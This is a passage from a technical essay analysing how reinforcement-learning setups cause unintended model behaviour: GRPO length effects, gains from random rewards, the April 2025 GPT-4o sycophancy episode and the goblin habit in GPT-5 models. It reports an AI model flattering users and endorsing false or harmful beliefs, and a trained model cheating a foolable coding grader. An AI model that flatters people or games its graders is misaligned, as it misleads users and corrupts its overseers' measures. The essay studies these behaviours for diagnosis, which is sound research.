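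An experiment could run all four combinations of keeping or removing the two divisions, with several seeds each. It would compare the policies at equal accuracy, using only questions that all of them still sometimes get wrong. If removing the length term made wrong answers to those questions shorter and right answers longer, that would strongly support the token argument. If both right and wrong answers became shorter, some other effect of the change would be a better explanation.

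Even if the length term were the main cause, longer wrong answers would not be reward hacking. The grader gives a wrong answer zero whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000, so the policy gains no reward from the extra length. Extra reasoning does earn reward when it helps the policy reach a right answer, but that is the intended behavior. The extra tokens in wrong answers would be wasted computation, caused by the way the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

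GRPO's first update is mathematically the same as an ordinary policy-gradient update with $\hat A_i/|y_i|$ as the reward. Under that reward, the long wrong answer in the first table scores higher than the short one (−0.001 versus −0.01), so one could say that dividing by length replaces a sound reward with a misspecified one. Keeping the grader's reward separate from the algorithm's weighting is more useful for diagnosis, though, because the problem is in the weighting and an engineer who rewrote the grader would be repairing the wrong part.

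The same behavior could become reward hacking if developers chose between training runs by response length, treating it as a measure of reasoning ability. Length would then be a proxy reward, and a run could score well just by producing longer wrong answers.

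## Improvement from random rewards

A run with random rewards is a useful control for any claim that a reward caused a behavior. Unlike removing GRPO's divisions, it leaves the algorithm unchanged and removes all information from the reward. If a coin toss decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, no kind of response earns more on average than any other, so the policy has nothing to exploit. Any change that still occurs must come from the algorithm, the starting model, the evaluation or chance.

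In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised a model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, by almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did.

### Five rewards for the same model

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO for 300 steps, without a KL penalty, and changed only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4 percent before training.

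| Reward | A response earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer was right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matched the starting model's most common one | 27.1 |
| Wrong | its answer matched a common wrong one | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information. Even rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to finish with an answer the grader can read, and Shao and colleagues point out that many wrong answers were close to the right ones.

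In Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, random and wrong-answer rewards nearly always left accuracy flat or lowered it. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

The researchers looked for a behavior that set Qwen2.5-Math apart and found that 65 percent of its answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it made up the output, but 60.9 percent of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0 percent of those without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent.

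Most of the gain came from questions on which the model switched from plain language to code. After 150 steps of random rewards, it answered 78 more of the 500 questions correctly than before. The 142 questions on which it switched account for 64 of the 78.

Code also helped without training. When the researchers made the model begin each answer by announcing that it would use Python, accuracy rose to 64.4 percent. When they then rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before. They report no such test for random rewards, so writing more code is a likely cause of the gain from random rewards but may not be necessary for it.

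### How clipping could favor likely answers

Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, random rewards give every response an average advantage of zero, and without clipping the expected update is also zero. Even if most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, that doesn't explain the improvement, because most of the penalized answers are right too.

Clipping can break this balance. It acts on the ratio of a token's updated probability to its earlier one. With the usual setting of ε = 0.2, a ratio above 1.2 cancels any further increase from a positive advantage but still allows a decrease from a negative one. A ratio below 0.8 does the reverse. The average push on a token is therefore

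- upward if the ratio is below 0.8,
- zero if it is between 0.8 and 1.2,
- downward if it is above 1.2.

A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 only has to exceed 0.024 before clipping pushes it down, while one that starts at 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible. Shao and colleagues argue that this difference favors whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tended to write code, which usually led it to right answers. Other models wrote no code, or wrote code that made their answers worse, so the same bias had nothing useful to strengthen.

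In the main comparison, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping and gave no reliable improvement without it. This ablation is weaker evidence that clipping caused the improvement than it first appears. When clipping was switched off in the code, results varied so much between seeds that some runs still improved a lot. Other runs avoided clipping by making only one update per batch of responses, but they had an eighth as many updates, so they may have failed to improve for lack of training.

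In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and settings and found the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that its average contribution was at most a seventeenth the size of the unclipped update. A contribution that small could still matter if it consistently pushed in one direction, because it would accumulate while random updates partly cancelled. If the updates were independent, a consistent push a seventeenth as large would match their combined effect after about 300 updates. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for the gain.

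The choice of algorithm still seems to matter. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL but could rise or fall considerably with PPO and GRPO. On a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO favored options that were already likely, while the most basic policy-gradient method did not.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the gains to falling entropy, where the policy concentrates its probability on fewer responses. However, in Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, accuracy improved while entropy rose.

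### Whether Qwen had seen the questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer the rival explanation that Qwen's training data contained the MATH-500 benchmark. They gave models the first 60 percent of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2 percent correctly.

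Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. Correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. They conclude that Qwen's skill at math can't explain the MATH-500 result, because that skill should have helped on the new problems too.

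The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in being pure calculation with long decimal answers, though, so a habit that helps with algebra or geometry might be useless there. Shao and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing the same trained policies on two editions of AIME. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training data ended, the gains from all rewards except correct ones ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, but the pattern fits the contamination account well. It would help to know whether the MATH-500 gains were larger on the questions that Qwen could complete from memory.

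Contamination and clipping could both be part of the cause. Wu and colleagues suggest that memorized answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping would favor. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that specific layers in Qwen models cause a switch to memorized answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also happen if the model had really improved.

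### How much of the gain came from a poor starting score

The gain also depends on how well the researchers measured the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than other evaluations of the same models. Better prompts and settings might therefore achieve much of the improvement without training. However, their comparison uses scores from different evaluations, and a better evaluation might also have raised the trained models' scores.

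An experiment by Shao and colleagues avoids this problem by changing only the prompt for the untrained model. Accuracy was 49.4 percent with Qwen's default prompt, 63.2 percent with a prompt from another research project, and 68.8 percent with a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text. The filler added 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Easier grading can explain only a little of this gain, because the share of answers in a readable format rose by just 5 points.

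The model reached similar final accuracy whether it was trained with the default prompt or with either of two better ones, so the gain was largest with the prompt that had the lowest starting score. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain also disappears if the untrained model answers without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Much of the 21.4-point gain is therefore probably due to the default prompt suiting the model poorly.

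### New problems and a different model

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence against contamination as a complete explanation. The researchers generated new arithmetic word problems and trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of its development. One version, from early in the final stage of pretraining, started at 13.5 percent accuracy. Random rewards raised this by 26.8 points on average, and four of the eight runs reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Memorized answers can't explain the improvement, since the problems were new.

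The effect was inconsistent across twelve versions from the same stage. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. The best runs also make random rewards look more effective than they are, because picking out those runs requires knowing the correct answers.

Chen and colleagues had proposed that random rewards help stronger models because they do less damage there. If *c* of *G* responses are correct, random rewards lose on average

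$$\frac{c(G-c)}{G}$$

of the push that correct rewards would give to the correct responses. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But this loss is the entire push, so random rewards don't favor correct responses on average at any level of accuracy. The loss is also 1.75 if only 2 responses are correct. The formula may help explain why stronger models train more steadily, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

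Mao and colleagues tested this account by training two versions of OLMo 2 on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. The responses and rewards were the same for both versions in each comparison, so the difference must come from the model being trained.

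In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, every run stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The policies may mainly have learned to follow the instruction more reliably, and the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism could be that superficial.

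The dispute remains open. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to present clipping as the explanation. The first version had left the exact mechanism to future work. Clipping is hard to reconcile with the unclipped runs by Chen and colleagues, and contamination alone doesn't easily explain the OLMo results. The evidence best supports a broader account, in which random updates sometimes strengthen a habit the model already has, and accuracy rises if the habit suits the task and the prompt wasn't already eliciting it. *Mirage or Method?* similarly finds that such effects depend on whether the model is already strong at the task. Nobody has yet explained why random updates so often strengthened a helpful habit in Qwen2.5-Math.

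### Using random rewards as a control

The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with random rewards as diagnostic controls. A fair control changes only the reward. It also needs several seeds, since a single run on OLMo 2 could have shown either a large gain or almost none.

Shuffling the real rewards among the responses to each prompt may give a better random reward than a coin toss, because it keeps the number of rewards the same while removing any link to quality. GRPO amplifies rewards that are rare within a group, so a fair coin produces quite different updates from a real reward that few responses earn.

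If a behavior appears just as strongly under random rewards, no error in the reward is needed to explain it. For example, a random-reward control for the PPO runs by Singhal and colleagues would show how much of the growth in answer length occurs even when the reward doesn't favor longer answers.

Random and correct rewards led Qwen2.5-Math to similar scores partly in different ways. With correct rewards, the share of answers with code rose at first but later fell as the model got better at reasoning in plain language. The 7.7-point difference between the two gains therefore doesn't measure how much correct rewards contributed to the 29.1-point gain.

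If a behavior doesn't appear under random rewards, the information in the real reward probably mattered, but the algorithm may still be part of the cause. For example, GRPO's division by length can favor long wrong answers only if the reward penalizes wrong answers more than right ones. Random rewards penalize both equally, so the effect would be absent from the control, which could wrongly suggest that the algorithm was not involved. Testing for this takes four sets of runs, with real and random rewards under both the original algorithm and a modified one.

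## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the experiments described so far, researchers could retrain a model with one thing changed and compare the results. OpenAI reported no such comparison after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company withdrew the update within days and attributed the flattery to a combination of several training changes.

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, ChatGPT also reassured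 people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from April 29, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including some intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

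OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. It thinks the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. It hedged every step of this explanation:

| Step | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| Each change contributed | "early assessment"; "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined" |
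| Together they weakened the primary signal | "we believe in aggregate" |
| User ratings favored flattery | "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw" |
| Memory made it worse | "in some cases", but "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it" |

Neither post includes reward weights, training curves or sycophancy scores, so outsiders can't check whether the model earned more reward by flattering users. The update can be a case of reward hacking only if it did.

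The posts also describe the thumbs ratings differently. The first describes them as something OpenAI already used in training, while the second calls the reward based on them "additional". OpenAI may have used the ratings in another form before. To test the explanation, one would remove the reward if it was new, or return it to its former weight if it was already in use.

OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial" when tested individually, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. The thumbs reward, for example, could have caused the flattery by itself and still passed.

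Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, give a more definite account. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They don't say what tests, if any, led to this conclusion.

### Rival explanations

At least four explanations could account for the flattery, and they predict different things.

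| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Users prefer flattery, so their ratings are a misspecified target | Training on the ratings alone increases flattery, however many ratings there are |
| The earlier reward already favored flattery | The primary signal scores a flattering response above a plain one with the same content |
| User memory made it worse | The same model flatters more with memory switched on |
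| The rewards had the wrong weights | With every reward kept, giving the primary signal more weight reduces flattery |

OpenAI's account combines the first and last explanations, since ratings that favor flattery do more damage when they have too much weight. The second explanation contradicts OpenAI's belief that the primary signal had been limiting flattery.

The results of OpenAI's A/B test, which gave candidate versions to a small share of users, fit the first explanation. Users preferred the responses of the version that OpenAI later released and were more likely to come back daily, but they may have liked its other improvements. OpenAI released this version even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off.

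The A/B test may have contributed to the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes, narrowed them down to a handful, and released the one that did best with users. This resembles best-of-*n*, but selects among whole models instead of responses. If flattery pleases users, this process can select an unusually flattering model even if no training reward favored flattery.

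Experiments in other settings show that memory can increase sycophancy without any retraining. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, on messages written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, and it rose for every model. A profile of somebody else made little difference. However, memory could explain a sudden increase in April only if the memory feature changed or the updated model responded to it more strongly.

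### Whether human ratings favor agreement

There was already evidence before the incident that human ratings might encourage sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed 15,000 human comparisons of responses from an Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful responses.

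In a test on 266 misconceptions, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a sycophantic response above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45 percent of the time. The test was difficult because each sycophantic response was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096.

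Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-*n* sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but some kinds increased during reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. If the same was true of GPT-4o, weakening a reward that discouraged flattery could have been enough to increase it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a reward's preference for agreement changes a policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with it in a share *p* of its responses. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the responses that agree and $m_0$ the average over the rest. The favored policy's share of agreeing responses then differs from *p* by

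$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. For example, if every agreeing response scores 0.5 points above the others and β = 0.25, $m_1$ is about 7.4 times $m_0$. A policy that agreed 20 percent of the time would then agree 65 percent of the time, but one that agreed 1 percent of the time would reach only 7 percent.

Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-*n* selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The agreeing responses came from a model instructed to support the user, so their encouraging tone may explain some of the difference in scores.

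The theory treats the reward as a single score, but it extends easily to a mix. Let *A* be 1 if a response is sycophantic and 0 otherwise. With weak optimization, sycophancy increases if *A* has a positive covariance with the total reward. For a primary signal $r_1$ and a thumbs reward $r_2$ with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, this covariance is

$$w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,r_1)+w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,r_2)$$

If the primary signal discourages sycophancy and the thumbs reward encourages it, their weights determine whether training increases or reduces sycophancy. This is a precise version of OpenAI's explanation. The company could have estimated each signal's covariance with sycophancy by scoring responses from the model before reinforcement learning.

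ChatGPT users may also reward agreement more than paid annotators do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more likely to reward agreement when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the mistake in it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. Across all claims, the gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts, and 10.6 points in Anthropic's data from paid workers. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and only 3.4 in Anthropic's data. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean test of the conjecture.

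Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues tested OpenAI's claim about GPT-4o. The first study predates the update, and the second used small public reward models one at a time. Their results make it plausible that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings encouraged flattery, but we can't learn from them how much weight OpenAI gave that reward or whether the primary signal had been limiting flattery.

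### What the rollback proves

Restoring the previous version undid all the update's changes at once. If the flattery decreased as a result, at least one of those changes had contributed to it. The public evidence that it decreased is informal. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced". When a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether she was a god, it answered that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt the day before the rollback, which could account for some of the improvement.

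The March version that OpenAI restored also had this problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. The rollback can therefore help explain only the increase in sycophancy in April. It doesn't show whether an earlier reward already favored flattery.

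An invented example shows why a rollback can't identify the responsible change. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 1.0 point below a plain one, and the update's other changes can raise the flattering response's score. Consider three cases:

- The thumbs reward adds 0.6, and the memory and fresher-data changes add 0.3 each.
- The thumbs reward adds 1.4, and the other changes add nothing.
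- The thumbs reward adds 1.4, the memory change adds 1.2, and the fresher data adds nothing.

The table shows the flattering response's total advantage. Training encourages flattery when this number is positive.

| Changes included in the run | All three needed | Thumbs reward responsible | Thumbs or memory sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Without thumbs | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
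| Without memory | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Without fresher data | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Without thumbs and memory | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Without thumbs and fresher data | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Without memory and fresher data | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| None of the three (rollback) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In all three cases, the full update encourages flattery and the rollback stops it, but removing one change at a time distinguishes the first two cases. When all three changes are needed, removing any one of them stops the flattery. In the third case, as in the earlier example of padding and overconfidence, no single removal stops it, so engineers would have to remove the thumbs reward and the memory change together.

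Real training effects may not simply add up, which is another reason to test pairs of changes, as in a two-by-two design. With five changes, there would be five single removals, ten pairs, the full update and the previous version, or 17 runs in all before repeating any with new seeds. OpenAI could have narrowed these down without more training by measuring sycophancy in the candidate versions it already had, since their recipes differed slightly.

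A few further runs would separate the rival explanations:

- Shuffle the thumbs scores among the responses to each prompt but keep their weight. If flattery still increases, the new reward did harm by diluting the primary signal. If it doesn't, the preferences in the ratings mattered.
- Keep every change and give the primary signal more weight. If flattery increases, the primary signal probably favored it already. A decrease would show that the signal can hold flattery in check, but not that its weight was the original mistake.
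- Test the updated and previous models with memory on and off, which requires no training.

Outsiders can't carry out the training runs without OpenAI's data and rewards. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 without having published any of these comparisons. It later gave a much more detailed account of how its GPT-5 models came to mention goblins so often.

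## Goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI had instructed its coding agent, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the habit largely to a reward for Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, and says the habit spread from there to other responses. OpenAI based this explanation on a series of observations and did not report a training run in which it removed only that reward.

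After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These figures make it unlikely that employees had just remembered a few funny examples. But a change in what users were asking about may have contributed to the increase, which OpenAI acknowledges may have started earlier.

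### One personality with most of the goblins

After GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". The ratio of mentions per response between Nerdy and everything else is therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, since a trend that affected all responses alike could not produce a ratio of 78 to 1. But the system prompt for Nerdy told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might be enough to make it mention goblins without any special reward. People who choose a personality called Nerdy may also talk more about fantasy games. Sending the same user messages with each personality's prompt would control for differences between users, but not for the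 effect of the prompt itself.

Changes over time are more informative. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart of how mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

The increase for Nerdy is about 40-fold. If the ratio of 78 is for GPT-5.4, and Default is typical of the other personalities, the ratio under GPT-5.2 was about 78 × 1.64 / 39.8, or 3.2. A playful prompt could easily explain a ratio of 3. Unless the prompt or the people using it changed a lot between the two releases, something in training must explain the rest.

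Goblin mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This adds little evidence that the reward caused the mentions, because Nerdy produced two thirds of them and retiring it would have reduced the total whatever the cause.

The clustering also helps explain why an outside test found so few goblins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post written just before OpenAI published its explanation, describes about an hour of experiments with short prompts. GPT-5.5 did not mention goblins in any of ten responses when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. When asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. The post concludes that the habit probably did not come from RLHF and may be a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

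These prompts were unlikely to settle the matter. A model that mentioned goblins in a quarter of its answers would still have about a 6 percent chance of not mentioning them in ten answers, and a request for one word leaves no room for a metaphor. The post also quotes Arena, a service that runs many companies' models, which saw the creature words in its own traffic without any instruction against them. That is better evidence that the habit existed outside ChatGPT, but it doesn't help identify the cause.

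### What the Nerdy reward preferred

OpenAI suspected that the goblins came from training its models to follow personality instructions. For each task, it used Codex to compare the rewards of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of those that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

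Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the possibility that outputs with goblins scored higher only because goblins appear in tasks that tend to score highly. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it checked, but for the reward to favor goblins in 76.2 percent of them, there must have been at least 21 (16 out of 21). If outputs with and without goblins were equally likely to score higher and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would favor goblins about 1.3 percent of the time. A search through dozens of reward signals could produce one such result by chance, but OpenAI already had a reason to suspect this one.

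The more serious problem is that outputs with goblins probably differed from the others in other ways too. OpenAI says only that the outputs came from the same task, although Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* calls them "otherwise similar answers". Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a playful response and nothing for a plain one, and half of all responses are playful. If goblins appear in 4 percent of playful responses and in no plain ones, responses with goblins all score 1 and the others average 0.49. The audit would find a large advantage for goblins even though the word has no effect on the reward.

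Counterfactual pairs would test what the reward favors. One could take responses with a goblin metaphor and change only the creature, once to a neutral word such as "problem" and once to another playful word such as "wizard". If the goblin version scores above both, the reward favors goblins specifically. If the goblin and wizard versions score equally well and above the neutral one, the reward favors playful wording in general. An easier baseline would be to repeat OpenAI's audit for a list of other playful words and check whether "goblin" stands out among them.

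The 40-fold increase is some evidence that general playfulness isn't the whole explanation. Suppose goblins appeared only in playful responses, and at a constant rate. Then making every response playful could produce such an increase only if at most one in 40 of GPT-5.2's Nerdy responses had been playful before, which is hard to believe given the Nerdy system prompt. However, responses that were already playful could also have become more so, for example by using several metaphors instead of one.

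Even a reward that scored all playful words equally might have produced goblins rather than wizards. If GPT-5.1 already wrote "goblin" more often than "wizard", the reward would have had more chances to reinforce "goblin", as with the junk answers in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. The starting policy would then explain why the model favored goblins, and the reward would explain why it mentioned them more over time.

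It also isn't clear why the reward favored creatures. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, guessed that a couple of human raters had been "really into" goblin-like imagery and that training had overemphasized their feedback. The audit fits this guess, but it also fits a judge model or written criteria that favored whimsical metaphors. New ratings from different people using the same criteria would help separate these explanations. If the preference disappeared, it was peculiar to the original sample of ratings. If it persisted, the criteria would be the more likely cause, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix it.

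### How far the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training both with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to other responses. Closer adherence to the Nerdy prompt evidently does not explain the whole increase, because mentions also rose without it.

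A cause that acted directly on all responses would produce the same pattern. If training adds δ to a rare word's log-odds regardless of the prompt, the word's probability rises by a factor of about $e^{\delta}$ with any prompt. For example, it might go from 2 to 4 percent with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02 to 0.04 percent without it. Transfer from the Nerdy reward could do this, and so could a second reward that applied to every response and gave slightly higher scores to whimsical metaphors. To test whether the Nerdy reward was responsible, one could repeat the training with the Nerdy rewards shuffled among the responses to each prompt. If goblin mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose just as much, the rise was not caused by which responses the Nerdy reward scored highly.

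The production figures also fit poorly with proportional transfer. Mentions rose 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under Default, and they fell under two other personalities. These figures come from users' conversations with two released models, while the training figures come from samples taken during training, so they measure different things. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two sets. Later training may have suppressed the habit in ordinary responses, or GPT-5.4 may have followed the Efficient and Professional prompts more closely. In the released models, most of the growth between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 occurred under the Nerdy personality.

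In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests of whether a goblin habit learned with one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned small language models to imitate responses that mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt in each run, and then measured mentions with other prompts. They did this for 15 system prompts, including the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training with that sentence, the habit stayed mostly limited to it, and the mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with it than the average with other prompts. When they instead trained a 4-billion-parameter model with "You are a helpful assistant", the rates were 56.0 percent with that prompt and 39.4 percent with others.

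Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt. Habits learned in training therefore spread to other prompts if the training changes this persona, but stay with the training prompt if the model was trained under a very different persona. Consistent with this, habits spread more widely when the model's internal activations under the training prompt resembled its activations with no system prompt.

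Training history mattered even more. The next table gives mention rates averaged over three training prompts:

| Training | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins with no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Goblins with one specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both, in that order | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0 percent in the last row was already there after the first stage. The second stage added another 21.6 points under prompts it never used, but it added almost nothing when it was the only training. So a persona reward may spread a habit much more easily if the model already shows some of it in its ordinary responses. GPT-5.1 would have met this condition because of its early goblins, but those would then need a separate explanation.

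This experiment trained the model to imitate responses that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only made goblins more likely. Reinforcement learning may also spread habits differently than imitation does. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a coding prompt and a grader that could be fooled. The model cheated on 49.8 percent of problems with the training prompt and on 41.8 percent with no system prompt. This supports OpenAI's general point that a rewarded habit can spread beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded, although a coding prompt may be much closer to the default persona than a prompt to act as a nerdy mentor is.

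### Goblins in the fine-tuning data

OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further. In the loop it proposes, training rewards playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate some of its own responses, which makes it still more likely to mention goblins.

A model that imitates a fair sample of its own responses should keep mentioning goblins at the same rate, so the loop raises the rate only if the fine-tuning examples contain more goblins than the model's ordinary responses do. If goblins appear in 7.8 percent of Nerdy responses and 0.1 percent of others, and 10 percent of the examples are Nerdy responses, then goblins appear in 0.1 × 7.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.87 percent of the examples, almost nine times the ordinary rate. Even if Nerdy responses make up only 2.5 percent of the examples,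 as they did of ChatGPT's traffic, the rate is 0.29 percent, nearly triple the ordinary rate. A second round of fine-tuning without Nerdy responses would keep the rate at its new level, unless the method for choosing examples also favored goblins.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy prompt was kept with these examples. If it was, the habit might have stayed limited to that prompt, as happened when Zhao and colleagues trained with one specific prompt.

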